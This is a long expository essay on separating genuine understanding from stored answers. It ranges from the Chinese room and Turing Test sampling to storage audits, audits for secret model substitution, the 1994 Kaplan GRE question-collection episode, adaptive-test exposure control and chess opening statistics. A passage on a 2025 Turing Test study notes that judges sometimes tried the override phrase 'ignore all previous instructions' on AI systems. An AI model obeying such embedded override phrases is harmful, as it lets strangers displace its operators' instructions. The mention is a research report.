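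William Rapaport accepts this only in the weak sense that the calculator has one of the abilities that count as thinking. The calculator lacks a full theory of arithmetic. It does not know what adding is or how the numeral "1" relates to the number, and it cannot set its own problems or interpret its own results. Rapaport also imagines that he never learned to add but has instructions for using a calculator. He would be adding when he pressed the right buttons, but he could still say, "I do not know how to add." On this view, following instructions to produce a sum does not guarantee the knowledge that Levesque attributes to the reader of Book B.

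Searle denies that following the rules provides any understanding, and says that adding machines also "understand nothing". A common objection, the *systems reply*, is that the person in the Chinese room may not understand Chinese, but the whole system of person, rules and paper does. Searle answers that the person could memorise everything and work outdoors. The person would then be the whole system and would still not know what any of the symbols meant.

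Levesque replies that this depends on the book. A book that explained how to translate Chinese into English and back would teach Chinese to anyone who memorised it. He thinks no feasible book could let someone produce fluent Chinese without teaching them the language.

But Searle's argument applies to formal rules of any length, so showing that a giant table is impossible does not refute it. Searle could accept every figure in the Summation Room and still say that someone who follows Book B in disguised symbols understands nothing about numbers. COVE's *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)* summarises his later, stronger argument that a computer's answer to 2 + 2 has no significance until a person interprets it, so the computer cannot really compute anything alone.

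The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes two other replies that apply to the memorised book. Hauser argues that Searle concludes too quickly that he understands nothing because he seems to understand nothing, since a person might understand without being aware of it. This supports Levesque's comparison with Bob. Others suggest that running the program could create a second mind, separate from that of the person following the rules. Such a mind is easier to imagine for a program that can discuss its breakfast and its opinion of Mao than for a pamphlet about adding digits.

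McDermott argues that an intelligent program could become a table like Block's and stay intelligent, which suggests that even Book A might deserve more credit. A machine could produce Book A from Book B by running the procedure on every possible list and storing the totals. McDermott does the same to a program that models a person, and the program eventually no longer needs its store of beliefs because the prepared replies already reflect every effect those beliefs could have.

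Critics compare such a table to a person who can find square roots only by looking them up. McDermott objects that this comparison treats the look-up step, which is only one part of the machine, as if it were the whole mind. If the same objection applies to the Summation Room, Levesque could be right that the person turning the pages is not adding, but it would remain open whether the person and the book together are adding.

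A coached examinee cannot use this defence if the helper wrote the answers, because McDermott treats a table that people fill in as a recording of their thoughts. He does not think every program merely relays its programmer's thoughts, since a game-playing program can find a forced win its programmer never saw. Similarly, whoever wrote Book B need never have thought of the total the examinee works out.

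An examiner who wants to test more than producing totals can ask about what Rapaport's calculator lacks. For example, they could ask why a carried digit moves one column to the left, or ask the examinee to invent a problem that the method would solve. Book B doesn't answer these questions, so the helper would have to prepare for them separately.

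## Random spot checks: repeated Turing Tests and audits of stored files

An examiner has time for only a few questions, however good they are. For this reason, Bradford and Wollowski (1994) argue in *A Formalization of the Turing Test* that an examination can at best give probabilistic information about the examinee. Computer scientists can measure the strength of such information in an *interactive proof*, where one party convinces another of a claim by answering a series of randomly chosen questions. The questioner never becomes certain, but can calculate the chance of being fooled and reduce it by asking more questions.

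### How an interactive proof works

Shieber gives an example that uses *graphs*, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if rearranging the points of one, with the lines still attached, can turn it into the other. Suppose an examinee claims that two graphs with thousands of points each are not isomorphic. The examiner cannot compare graphs of this size directly, but can test the claim as follows:

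1. The examiner secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The examiner scrambles the chosen graph and shows the result to the examinee.
3. The examinee says which graph it came from.

If the claim is true, an examinee who can tell the graphs apart is right every time. If it is false, the scrambled graph could have come from either original, so the examinee must guess and is right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly in all k rounds is 1 in 2^k, which is about one in a million after 20 rounds. A helper cannot improve these odds, because the right answer depends on coin tosses that the examiner keeps secret.

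The proof convinces only the person who tossed the coins. Anyone who knew the tosses in advance could produce a perfect transcript without knowing anything about the graphs. Shieber sees the same problem in a "cooked demo", where the questioner sticks to a line of conversation the program is known to handle well. The transcript looks impressive to outsiders, who cannot tell how the questioner chose the questions.

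A program can also defeat the method by taking part in two tests at once. Shieber gives a six-line program that relays each judge's messages live to the other, so the two judges are really talking to each other.

### From a sample of conversations to a general capacity

Passing one Turing Test proves little, since even random typing could produce a sensible conversation by extraordinary luck. Shieber wants evidence that the examinee has a *general capacity* to respond sensibly, including in conversations nobody has tried.

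He compares this to estimating how much of a dartboard is red by throwing darts at random. If exactly half the board is red, there is a 31% chance that at least three out of four darts will land in the red. The chance that at least 75 out of 100 will land there is only about 1 in 3.5 million.

For the Turing Test, Shieber sets two thresholds. An examinee has the general capacity if it would respond sensibly in more than 1/2 of all possible conversations. To pass, it must do so in at least 3/4 of k conversations drawn uniformly at random. The chance that an examinee without the capacity passes is less than e^(−ck), where

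c = (3/4 − 1/2)² / (2 × (1 − 1/2)) = 0.0625

The table compares this bound with the exact probability for an examinee who responds sensibly in exactly half of all conversations.

| Conversations | Shieber's bound | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.002 | 3 × 10^−7 |
| 300 | 7 × 10^−9 | 7 × 10^−19 |
| 1,000 | 7 × 10^−28 | 7 × 10^−59 |

Shieber rounds the bound for 300 conversations to 1 in 10^10 and says that testing all of humanity at that rate should produce no false passes. The formula gives about 1 in 140 million, which would allow up to 58 false passes among eight billion people. His conclusion still holds because the exact probability is far below the bound. The bound also overstates how many conversations the examiner needs to reduce the error to 1%, giving 74 when the exact calculation gives 25.

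Each conversation has to last at least a minute so that even a store the size of the universe could not hold a complete tree for it. At one minute each, 25 conversations take 25 minutes and 300 take five hours.

Setting the first threshold at half of all conversations barely reduces the storage the helper needs. With 20 possible questions at each point, preparing for only half of the conversations saves about as much storage as shortening a complete tree by a quarter of a question. A helper who falls far short of a complete tree therefore also falls far short of half a tree. Shieber connects the two counts by using sampling to show that the examinee can handle a large share of all conversations, and the storage count to show that no table could hold that many.

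The number of conversations needed depends on the thresholds. Shieber says that a stricter definition of capacity, such as 80%, would change only the constant c. But if the definition is 80% and the pass mark is 85%, c falls to 0.00625, and the examiner needs ten times as many conversations for the same bound. The pass mark cannot go much higher, because ordinary people sometimes give odd replies and must still be able to pass.

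Shieber also treats the bound as the probability that an examinee who has passed lacks the capacity, but that probability depends on what share of all examinees lack it. If 990 out of 1,000 examinees lack the capacity and 1% of them pass by luck, about ten pass without it. If the ten who have the capacity also pass, about half of the examinees who pass lack it.

### Auditing a file without reading it

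Companies that store other people's files might delete data that customers rarely open and sell the space again, or hide an accidental loss to protect their reputation. Downloading a huge file to check it would be slow and expensive. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007), in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, proposed checking random samples instead.

The customer divides the file into blocks and uses a secret key to calculate a short *tag* for each one. The customer uploads the blocks and tags, and can then delete its own copies of both. To run an audit, the customer sends the storage company a challenge that specifies a random set of blocks. The company's server combines those blocks and their tags into a single short proof, which the customer checks with the key. If the server has lost any of the chosen blocks, it cannot produce a valid proof without guessing what they contained.

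A longer version of the paper, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, gives the example of a server that has lost 1% of a file's 10,000 blocks. A challenge covering 460 random blocks detects the loss with more than 99% probability. Each block has a 99% chance of being intact, so the chance that all 460 are intact is at most 0.99^460, or 0.98%, which is the c^k formula with 99% coverage.

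The formula depends on the proportion of blocks lost, not the size of the file. If the same proportion is lost from a file ten times larger, ten times as many blocks are missing, so each check is just as likely to find one. Size makes a small difference only because the customer never checks the same block twice. To detect a 1% loss with 99% probability, the customer has to check 368 blocks in a file of 1,000, 448 in a file of 10,000 and 459 in a file of a million.

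An examiner who can draw questions at random gets the same benefit. If the tree covers 99% of the possible questions, 459 probes are enough whether there are a million possible questions or 10^200.

Random checks often miss very small losses. If only one block in 10,000 is missing, 460 checks have a 4.6% chance of finding it, and the customer would need 9,900 checks to reach 99%. Even a small loss can matter, because changing a single bit may make an encrypted file unreadable.

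Ateniese and colleagues solve this problem by adding spare blocks, from which the customer can reconstruct a few missing ones. In one arrangement, each group of 128 data blocks gets 12 spare blocks, so the customer can recover from any 12 losses in the group. The customer also hides which blocks belong to the same group. An attacker then has to delete so many blocks to destroy data that random checks are likely to find the damage. Checking 1,137 blocks keeps the chance of destroying data without detection below 1 in 100,000, however many blocks the attacker deletes.

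An examiner cannot add spare blocks to a subject, but can ask questions that each depend on several facts. Suppose the helper has supplied 99% of the relevant facts and each question needs ten of them, chosen independently. The examinee can answer only about 90% of these questions, so 46 are enough, compared with 459 questions that each test one fact. The file audit goes much further, combining all 460 checks into one challenge.

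A server that has stored the whole file should pass an audit, because the customer is paying for storage. But an examinee who has memorised every answer also passes a Turing Test, even though the examiner wanted to find out whether the examinee understands.

### What uniform sampling buys and what it costs

When every question is equally likely, the helper gains nothing by guessing which ones the examiner will ask, and coverage equals the share of questions prepared. Likewise, a storage company cannot reduce its risk of being caught by deleting only the blocks that customers rarely open, because an audit is as likely to include those blocks as any others.

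To sample uniformly, however, the examiner needs a list of questions or a rule for generating them. The blocks of a file are numbered, and an examiner can create one of Levesque's sums by drawing random digits. Conversation has no comparable list or rule. By McDermott's estimates, only about one in 10^621 of the 500-character messages a judge could type follows even his loose rules for English. An examiner who drew at random from all of these messages would get only gibberish, to which "What do you mean?" is a sensible reply. A machine that stored only that reply would be covered for almost every message and would pass Shieber's test.

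Shieber's argument therefore works only if the examiner draws from meaningful conversations, and nobody has a list of those. Even meaningful random questions can be pointless. An examiner who wants to know whether someone understands a program that searches a list of names could pick two names at random and ask which comes first alphabetically. There are millions of such questions, but someone could answer them all without understanding the search.

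Real examiners choose questions that seem natural to them. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) analysed 1,023 games in which an examiner exchanged messages with a person and an AI system for up to five minutes and then decided which was the person. The examiners made small talk in 61% of games, asked about things like opinions, emotions and experiences in 50%, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they said something strange or tried a trick such as "ignore all previous instructions", but they seldom did either.

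Most of the AI systems in these games were language models, which compose their replies during the conversation, so the results don't measure how long a stored tree would last. The exception was ELIZA, an old keyword-matching program that examiners mistook for the person in 23% of games. Repeating the test would expose ELIZA quickly, because if the games were independent, it would win at least ten out of 20 only about 0.8% of the time.

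Shieber acknowledges that his bound requires independent, uniform draws and that real judges base new questions on earlier answers. He points out that basing questions on earlier answers can, in theory, make errors much rarer. It should do so when an examiner follows up weak answers, but an examiner who falls back on familiar questions makes the helper's job easier.

### Allowing for honest mistakes

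Suppose an honest solver answers 90% of probes correctly and a coached examinee answers 60%. If a single wrong answer meant failure, ten probes would reduce the coached examinee's chance of passing to 0.6%, but would also fail 65% of honest solvers.

The examiner therefore has to limit both *false alarms* (failing an honest solver) and *misses* (passing a coached examinee). If the number of probes is fixed in advance, the examiner needs 42 to keep both errors to 1% or less, more than four times as many as when no honest mistakes are tolerated. The examiner should then pass anyone who gives no more than nine wrong answers.

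Auditors of AI services face a similar problem, because a company that sells access to a language model may secretly send some requests to a cheaper one. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, detect this by asking for short random strings, such as coin tosses or digits. Models' attempts at randomness are biased, and the bias differs from model to model. The genuine model sometimes produces an atypical string too, so the audit raises an alarm only if there are too many.

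The auditor first tries the method on known models to work out how many queries will keep false alarms and misses within chosen limits. That number is roughly inversely proportional to the share of requests sent to the substitute, which corresponds to the share of questions a helper missed. When the substitute handled 30% of requests, the audit caught it 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. These figures exclude pairs of models too similar to tell apart reliably.

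### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

An examiner doesn't have to fix the number of probes in advance. An examinee who gets the first six questions wrong is very unlikely to be an honest solver, so asking another 36 would waste time. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a *sequential test*, which checks after every observation whether there is enough evidence to stop.

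The examiner keeps track of a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability that a coached examinee would give the results so far, divided by the probability that an honest solver would. With the same 60% and 90% as before, the test works like this:

- The ratio starts at 1.
- A right answer multiplies it by 0.6 / 0.9, or 2/3.
- A wrong answer multiplies it by 0.4 / 0.1, or 4.
- If the ratio reaches 0.99 / 0.01 = 99, the examiner stops and fails the examinee.
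- If the ratio falls to 1/99, the examiner stops and passes the examinee.

These limits keep both kinds of error to about 1%. Four wrong answers in a row end the examination, because 4^4 is 256. Passing takes at least 12 right answers. An examinee who makes one mistake needs 15 right answers to pass, or 16 probes in total.

The average length depends on how fast the logarithm of the ratio moves. For a coached examinee, the average change per probe is 0.6 × ln(2/3) + 0.4 × ln 4 = 0.311. For an honest solver, it is 0.9 × ln(2/3) + 0.1 × ln 4 = −0.226. The limits are at ln 99 = 4.595 in either direction. Since 99% of examinations end at the correct limit and 1% at the wrong one, the average distance covered is 0.98 × 4.595 = 4.503. This gives

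- 4.503 / 0.311 ≈ 14 probes for a coached examinee
- 4.503 / 0.226 ≈ 20 probes for an honest solver.

The true averages are slightly higher, because the last answer usually takes the ratio past the limit rather than exactly to it. They are still at most about half the fixed test's 42 probes. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*, reductions of 50% or more are common. In 1948, Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average in either case.

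That guarantee applies only if the examinee's true success rate is one of the two assumed. The ratio drifts in neither direction for someone who answers about 77% of probes correctly, such as a coached examinee who understands part of the work. The examination then takes roughly 40 probes on average and sometimes far more, so the examiner should set a maximum.

The two rates also have to be far enough apart. If better coaching raises the coached examinee's success rate from 60% to 80%, the average numbers of probes rise from 14 and 20 to about 101 and 123, which few oral examinations could fit in.

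Follow-ups complicate the calculation because they depend on earlier questions. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, the limits on errors still hold in such cases, but the formulas for average test length do not. The examiner also has to know how likely each kind of examinee is to answer the follow-up correctly, given the earlier questions and answers.

*Betting against the simulator* (2026) tests an audit of a language-model service in which the auditor chooses each prompt based on earlier results and stops when the evidence is strong enough. When the service sent some queries to a cheaper model, the fastest version of the audit detected this after 23 to 50 queries. False alarms occurred in at most 5.3% of runs, close to the intended 5%. The audit worked because the auditor compared each reply with the genuine model's replies to the same prompt; comparing it with replies to a random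 prompt produced a false alarm in every run.

An auditor can also presume that a service is cheating until the evidence shows otherwise. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) describes such an audit for customers who pay extra for a model to reason at greater length. The auditor sends pairs of requests, one at the expensive setting and one at a cheaper setting, and certifies the service only if the evidence against cheating reaches a ratio of 20. This keeps the chance of certifying a cheating service at or below 5%, whenever the audit stops. The auditor gives up and leaves the service uncertified after three times the number of pairs that an honest service should need, or after 20 pairs if that is more.

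## The 1994 GRE computer test: memorising a finite question bank

An examiner who draws questions from a fixed list reveals part of the list each time the exam is given. Someone helping later candidates can therefore send people to take the exam first and report the questions. In 1994 Kaplan, an American test-preparation company, did this with the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which many graduate schools use to choose students.

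The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, had introduced an *adaptive* computer version in November 1993. It chose each question based on the examinee's earlier answers, so people who were doing well got harder questions. The computer test was about half as long as the paper one, and people could take it on almost any day. ETS offered the paper test only four times a year, with new questions each time. The computer test reused questions from a stock called a *question bank* or *pool*. "We don't have an infinite supply of questions," said Nancy Cole, the president of ETS, in the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994).

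The right answer to each question is the same whatever came before it, so a helper doesn't need an answer tree even though the test adapts. If the bank holds 400 questions, 400 stored answers cover every possible test.

### How Kaplan collected the questions

According to FairTest's *ETS and Test Cheating*, which draws on court documents, two ETS test developers wrote a year before the launch that examinees might pass questions to friends or a coaching school. They also feared that a group might pool what its members remembered. *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm CAT* (Stocking, 1993), an ETS research report, said that continual testing from large, expensive pools required new ways to control how often each question appeared.

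ETS nevertheless used a single pool from November 1993 to September 1994 and a second one for the next three months. When New York legislators held a hearing on computerised testing in May 1994, ETS told them that the GRE used "many pools of questions simultaneously".

*Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd* (Motz, 1997), the judge's opinion in the later lawsuit, reports that 22 Kaplan employees took the test in the second half of 1994. Four of them, including Jose Ferreira, who ran Kaplan's GRE courses, went in August and saw the first pool. Three more went between late October and mid-November, after ETS had changed pools, and the questions they remembered overlapped heavily. Kaplan then sent another 15 to take the test in different parts of the country. Ferreira compiled a list of about 200 questions from the reports of the last 18.

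According to the Los Angeles Times, Kaplan told ETS that it had 70% to 80% of the questions on the test. If both figures are right, the second pool held between 250 and 290 questions.

Kaplan sent ETS the list on 10 December. Cole allegedly replied that the questions were old, so Kaplan sent two more employees, who found the same questions still in use. ETS suspended the test for the last week of December and offered it on fewer days in the following months. It also began to rotate question pools and sped up work on new ones. Cole later testified that "one or two good memorizers" could have given a later examinee a substantial advantage.

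ETS sued Kaplan within weeks. Judge Motz dismissed the claims of fraud, breach of contract and unauthorised access to stored communications, but left the copyright claim for trial. The two sides settled in January 1998. Kaplan paid $150,000 and agreed not to memorise and reproduce ETS questions again (Viadero, 1998, *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*).

Kaplan showed that the method worked, but the company acknowledged that it had no evidence of actual cheating by students, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Kaplan Settles Dispute Over Computer Exams* (1998). Motz thought Kaplan might have exaggerated how easy the job was. Ferreira told reporters that there was "no organized plan", although more than a dozen employees had taken the test within a few weeks.

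Clearer evidence of cheating came in 2002. Examinees in China, Taiwan and South Korea used websites that listed GRE questions, according to Bungaro, Matteucci and colleagues (2026) in *A new method for cheating detection during computerized adaptive testing*. So many examinees used these sites that a paper test replaced the adaptive one.

### How much of the bank a group can collect

Suppose a bank holds N questions, each sitting uses n of them, and m people memorise everything they see. If the computer picks questions at random, one person fails to see a given question with probability 1 − n/N. All m people fail to see it with probability (1 − n/N)^m. The group's expected coverage is therefore

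coverage = 1 − (1 − n/N)^m.

If a bank held 400 questions and each sitting used 30 (illustrative figures, not the GRE's), each person would see 7.5% of the bank. Together, 22 people would see about 82% of it, and reaching 90% would take 30 people.

People forget some of the questions, so n should be the number each person remembers. If each remembers only ten out of 30, the coverage from 22 people falls to 43%, and reaching 90% takes 91 people. The same formula gives a rough check on Kaplan's claim. If the computer chose questions at random, 18 people would each have to remember around 20 to collect 200 from a pool of about 270. That is a lot, but The Christian Science Monitor calls the people Kaplan used expert test takers.

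With a bank ten times larger, at 4,000 questions, the helper needs about ten times as many people to reach 90%, or 306 if they remember everything. Enlarging a bank is therefore a much weaker defence than asking questions whose answers depend on one another, since each such question multiplies the helper's work.

Gaps in the store also do less harm here than in an oral examination. At 82% coverage, an examinee has about a 0.3% chance of already knowing all 30 questions, but they can lose at most one mark on each unfamiliar question and may be able to answer it honestly. Someone who can answer half of the unfamiliar questions would get about 91% right.

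### Why choosing the best question helps the helper

An adaptive test does not choose at random. In the usual method, the computer estimates the examinee's ability and picks the question that will improve the estimate most. For a question that examinees cannot guess, the standard measure of this improvement is

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

where P is the chance that the examinee answers correctly. The *discrimination*, a, expresses how sharply the question separates stronger examinees from weaker ones.

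A question is most informative when the examinee has an even chance of getting it right, because the examiner learns little from an answer that was nearly certain. Discrimination matters even more, since doubling it multiplies the information by four. If an examinee has between a 7% and 93% chance of correctly answering a question with a discrimination of 2, that question is more informative than a perfectly matched one with a discrimination of 1. The computer therefore keeps choosing a few excellent questions and hardly uses the rest.

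The start of the test is especially predictable. If the computer begins with the same estimate of ability for everyone and always picks the most informative question, everyone gets the same first question and one of at most two second questions, depending on whether their first answer was right. *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* (2025) warns that people can memorise and share such a small set, and so get high scores without the ability the test measures.

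Researchers measure this concentration by the *overlap* between sittings, the share of questions that two examinees have in common. Chang and Zhang (2002) proved in *Hypergeometric Family and Item Overlap Rates in Computerized Adaptive Testing* that if every question has an equal chance of selection, the number of questions in common follows the hypergeometric distribution, which also describes how many marked balls turn up in a handful taken from a bag. The result holds for groups of any size, and they proposed its averages as a benchmark for real tests.

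With a bank of 400 questions and 30 per sitting, two examinees share n²/N = 2.25 questions on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Three examinees have an average of 0.17 questions in common. Lin (2010), in *Controlling Test Overlap Rate in Automated Assembly of Multiple Equivalent Test Forms*, distinguishes *item sharing*, which counts questions that everyone in a group has seen, from *item pooling*, which compares one examinee's questions with those of a group. Pooling matters more to a helper, because a single memoriser can add a question to the store.

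Chen, Ankenmann and Spray (1999), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Item Exposure Rate and Test Overlap Rate*, found a simple formula for overlap when selection is uneven. They define a question's *exposure* as the share of sittings in which it appears. In a large number of sittings,

overlap = average exposure + (variance of exposure / average exposure).

The average exposure is n/N whatever method the computer uses to select questions. Random selection makes the variance zero, which gives the lowest possible overlap. Favouring some questions increases both the variance and the overlap.

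Chen and colleagues cite a simulation of an adaptive test with 30 questions per sitting and no limit on how often each question could be used. With a pool of 360 questions, the overlap between sittings was 37%, compared with 8.3% under random selection. Doubling the pool to 720 reduced the overlap only to 34%, whereas under random selection it would have halved to 4.2%. Random selection would produce a 34% overlap with a pool of just 88 questions, so most of the 720 added almost no protection.

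Overlap is also how much of the next examinee's test one memoriser with a perfect memory could pass on. Suppose that 40 of the 400 questions each appear in half of all sittings, so that they fill 20 of the 30 places, and that the other 360 are equally likely to fill the remaining ten. The table shows how many of the next examinee's questions a group of memorisers will have seen.

| Memorisers | Coverage with random selection | Coverage with uneven selection |
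|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 34% |
| 3 | 21% | 61% |
| 5 | 32% | 69% |
| 10 | 54% | 75% |
| 22 | 82% | 82% |
| 30 | 90% | 86% |

Uneven selection greatly helps a small group, which soon collects the 40 popular questions, but slightly hinders a large one, because the rare questions take longer to turn up. In this example, the helper needs 43 people to reach 90%, rather than the 30 needed under random selection. Cole's remark about one or two good memorisers fits the top of the table.

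The helper can do better by choosing memorisers of the right ability. Lin notes that overlap tends to be much greater between examinees of similar ability, since the computer gives them questions of similar difficulty. Expert memorisers mostly see hard questions. An examinee who has their list and starts well will also get hard questions, which are the ones the list covers best.

### Limiting how often a question appears

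A common defence, which James Sympson and Rebecca Hetter proposed in 1985, limits the share of sittings in which each question appears. After the computer selects a question, it decides at random whether to use it or move on to another. If it would select a question in 50% of sittings and the limit is 20%, it should use the question only 40% of the times it selects it. The tester finds the right percentage for each question by running many simulated tests, because holding back one question makes the computer select others more often.

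Limiting exposure can greatly reduce overlap. In a simulation of 7,000 sittings, each with 20 questions from a pool of 360, Chen and colleagues report an overlap of about 30% without any limit. Making the computer cover six areas of mathematics in fixed proportions hardly changed this. Adding a 20% exposure limit brought the overlap below 10%, not far above the minimum of 5.6%.

But even with a 20% limit, 150 questions can fill every 30-question sitting, however large the bank is. If the computer used only those 150 questions, 11 memorisers would give 91% coverage, and adding thousands of others to the bank would not improve security. Wainer's *Rescuing Computerized Testing by Breaking Zipf's Law* (2000) found a similar weakness in real methods. Under the exposure limits then in use, a bank had to grow exponentially for its security to grow linearly, which no tester could afford.

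*Severity of Organized Item Theft in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Yi, Zhang and Chang, 2006) compared how well three adaptive methods withstood organised theft. The method that chose the most informative question subject to a Sympson–Hetter limit was the most vulnerable, probably because the limit restricts only the most frequently chosen questions and leaves the rest as unevenly used as before.

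They also found that theft could do very severe damage, especially if the thieves took the test soon after a pool came into use, because they then had more time to profit from what they memorised. Yi and colleagues published a further simulation study of organised theft in 2008. Its model assumed that later examinees always answered a stolen question correctly, according to Liu, Han and Li (2019) in *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing*. That is the worst case, because in practice a leak may take time to spread and some people will misremember the answer.

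Another defence is to use several pools. Zhang and Chang (2005), in *The Effectiveness of Enhancing Test Security by Using Multiple Item Pools*, worked out when this is better than using one large pool, assuming random selection. It matters when each pool is used. Suppose a tester splits the 400 questions into two pools of 200, and the computer assigns each examinee to a pool at random. The split achieves nothing, because each memoriser still has a 7.5% chance of seeing any given question, and 22 people still collect 82% of the questions on average.

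If the tester instead uses the pools one at a time, and all 22 memorisers take the test while the first is in use, they collect 97% of that pool and none of the second. Examinees who take the test before the change are better prepared than they would have been with a single pool, but those who take it afterwards have no stored answers. Rotation therefore works only if the tester changes pools faster than the helper can collect questions and pass them on. If the tester brings back an old pool, any list the helper kept becomes useful again.

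### Detecting questions that have leaked

Exposure limits reduce the risk of a leak but do nothing about a question that has already leaked. High exposure doesn't prove that a question is compromised. *Defining Item Compromise* (Zara, 2006) describes the link between exposure and compromise as probabilistic.

Liu and colleagues look for leaked questions by analysing examinees' answers. Because an adaptive test matches questions to ability, the share of people who answer a given question correctly should stay roughly constant. This share is about 50% if the question can't be guessed, and about 65% if a guess has a one-in-five chance of being right. It rises when the question leaks. The method fits a curve to the daily results, flags the question if wrong answers are becoming significantly rarer, and estimates when the leak began.

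They also examined records from a large testing programme that rotated its pool every ten days. Some questions showed no change, while others showed the pattern of a slow or fast leak. Questions may therefore have enough time to spread even when the pool is rotated often.

This method can raise an alarm only after many examinees have seen a leaked question. Bungaro and colleagues propose acting during the examination, by measuring how long the examinee takes over each question. People tend to answer questions they have seen before unusually quickly. After each answer, the computer compares all the response times so far with those expected at the examinee's usual speed. If the differences are too large, it switches to questions from a more secure bank. The only effect on an honest examinee flagged by mistake is getting different questions.

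In simulations, this brought cheaters' scores much closer to their true ability without affecting other examinees' scores. The first version had trouble with examinees who worked at a constant speed, because someone who knew all the answers could be fast throughout and have that speed treated as their normal pace. A second version therefore also checks for suspicious speed near the start. Neither version would easily catch an examinee who waits a plausible time before answering. A helper could supply those delays with the answers, much as McDermott's imaginary table stores a typing schedule with each reply.

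### Larger banks and machine-written questions

Recent adaptive tests still draw on fixed banks, and the share of questions that test-takers have in common varies widely. *CodeGENCAT* (2026), which selects programming problems for students, compared several methods after five questions. With the best method, two students shared about 25% of their questions on average, the same overlap as random selection from a bank of only 20 problems. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), which chooses questions from existing collections to test language models, had an overlap of 13% to 24%. It also found that shorter tests concentrated more heavily on the most informative questions, so using adaptive testing to save probes also makes the questions easier to predict.

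The Duolingo English Test, an online language examination, has gone much further in spreading its questions out. Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues (2026), in *S2A3*, describe a method that makes a question's chance of selection proportional to

w × information^β

where w is a weight that holds back overused questions. Setting β to zero and all the weights to 1 gives every question an equal chance. A very large β makes the computer always take the most informative question, and values in between trade some accuracy for variety.

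In 100,000 simulated sittings of two vocabulary tasks, no question went to more than 1.24% of examinees, or to more than 6% of those at any one level of ability. To reach 90% coverage, a helper would need to send at least 185 people of mixed ability to memorise questions, or at least 38 at the same level as the examinee. The method still did not use the questions evenly. By one measure, the bank's effective size was between 294 and 302, about half its theoretical maximum of 595.

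The method also makes it easier to replace old questions. Testers traditionally try a new question on hundreds of people to measure its difficulty, and it may leak before it counts towards anyone's score. Sharpnack and colleagues instead predict its difficulty from features such as how common a word is, and use it in the real examination straight away. The question has little influence on scores until enough people have answered it to estimate its difficulty reliably.

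Language models can write new questions quickly, but a helper can use them too. Wang, Prendergast and Lottridge (2025), in *New Exam Security Questions in the AI Era*, asked three models to write questions for an American family medicine exam, using only public descriptions of a doctor's work. They also gave GPT-4o, one of the three, the exam board's confidential guidelines and sample questions. They used two programs to score how similar the questions were in meaning, and treated 0.65 or more as high similarity.

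The average similarity between the two kinds of question was between 0.64 and 0.87 for high blood pressure, depending on the model and the scoring program, but between 0.42 and 0.47 for immunisation. A helper may therefore be able to approximate part of a secret bank without stealing anything, at least on narrow topics. The evidence is indirect, because the comparison was with other machine-written questions and not with the board's actual examination. Questions with similar wording can also have different right answers.

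The same scores show a problem with machine-written banks. Ten questions about high blood pressure that Claude 4 Sonnet wrote from the public description had an average similarity of 0.93 on one program and 0.98 on the other. Wang and colleagues count scores of 0.90 or above as near-duplicates. A bank of 4,000 such questions could contain far fewer that need different answers, and the pooling formula would then give far fewer than 306 memorisers. Newer models or better instructions might produce more variety.

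Memorising a question bank can amount to studying the subject if the bank is large and varied. Wang and colleagues suggest that producing thousands of good practice questions might be closer to intensive study than to theft. This is especially plausible for a vocabulary test, because a candidate who had learned the answers to a large enough bank would know many English words.

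## Chess opening preparation: how deep a memorised tree lasts

GRE coaches could collect answers one at a time because each answer stayed the same whatever came before it. In chess, the best move depends on the moves already played, so a player preparing for a game has to memorise a tree of replies.

In chess, White and Black take turns moving one piece, and every game starts from the same arrangement. One player's turn is a *half-move*, and two half-moves make a numbered move. Serious players study the *opening*, the first phase of the game, by choosing a reply to each move they expect and memorising it. Coaches, books, databases and chess programs act as the helper before the game, since the rules forbid outside help during play. The opponent is the examiner, who can leave the tree at any turn by playing a move the player has not prepared for.

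### Possible games and played games

Chess has 20 possible move sequences after one half-move, 400 after two, 8,902 after three, 197,281 after four and 4,865,609 after five. Many sequences lead to the same position, but storing one answer for every position is still infeasible. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, put the number of legal positions at about 10^43, so a helper with ten trillion answers could cover one position in 10^30.

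*A study of memory effects in a chess database* (Schaigorodsky, Perotti and Billoni, 2015) found that 1.4 million games began with only 6,279 different sequences of four half-moves, or 3% of the possible ones. The most popular sequence, in which both sides advance the pawn in front of the king and then bring out a knight, began 7.8% of the games.

Blasius and Tönjes (2007), in *Zipf law in the popularity distribution of chess openings*, counted how many of 1.4 million recorded games began with each sequence, up to 40 half-moves. At any given depth, the number of sequences that occur n times is roughly proportional to n^−α, which is a *power law*. If α is 1, there are half as many sequences at twice the popularity. If α is 2, there are a quarter as many. The exponent rises steadily with depth, and in its simplest form their formula is

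α = 1 + (d − 1) / ln N

where d is the number of half-moves and N is the number of games. For 1.4 million games, α rises by about 0.07 per half-move and reaches 2 at about half-move 15. Before that point, a small number of fashionable openings account for most games. At half-move 12, for example, the most popular 23% of openings contain 80% of the games. Beyond half-move 15, rare sequences together make up the majority. Blasius and Tönjes stress that this follows from the statistics of repeated choices, and does not mean that players start behaving differently.

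The slope is less certain at the start of the game. Schaigorodsky and colleagues measured exponents of 1.10, 1.29, 1.47 and 1.59 after one to four half-moves, while the formula gives 1.00 to 1.21. Both sets of exponents rise with depth, as do those for Go in *Weiqi games as a tree* (2015).

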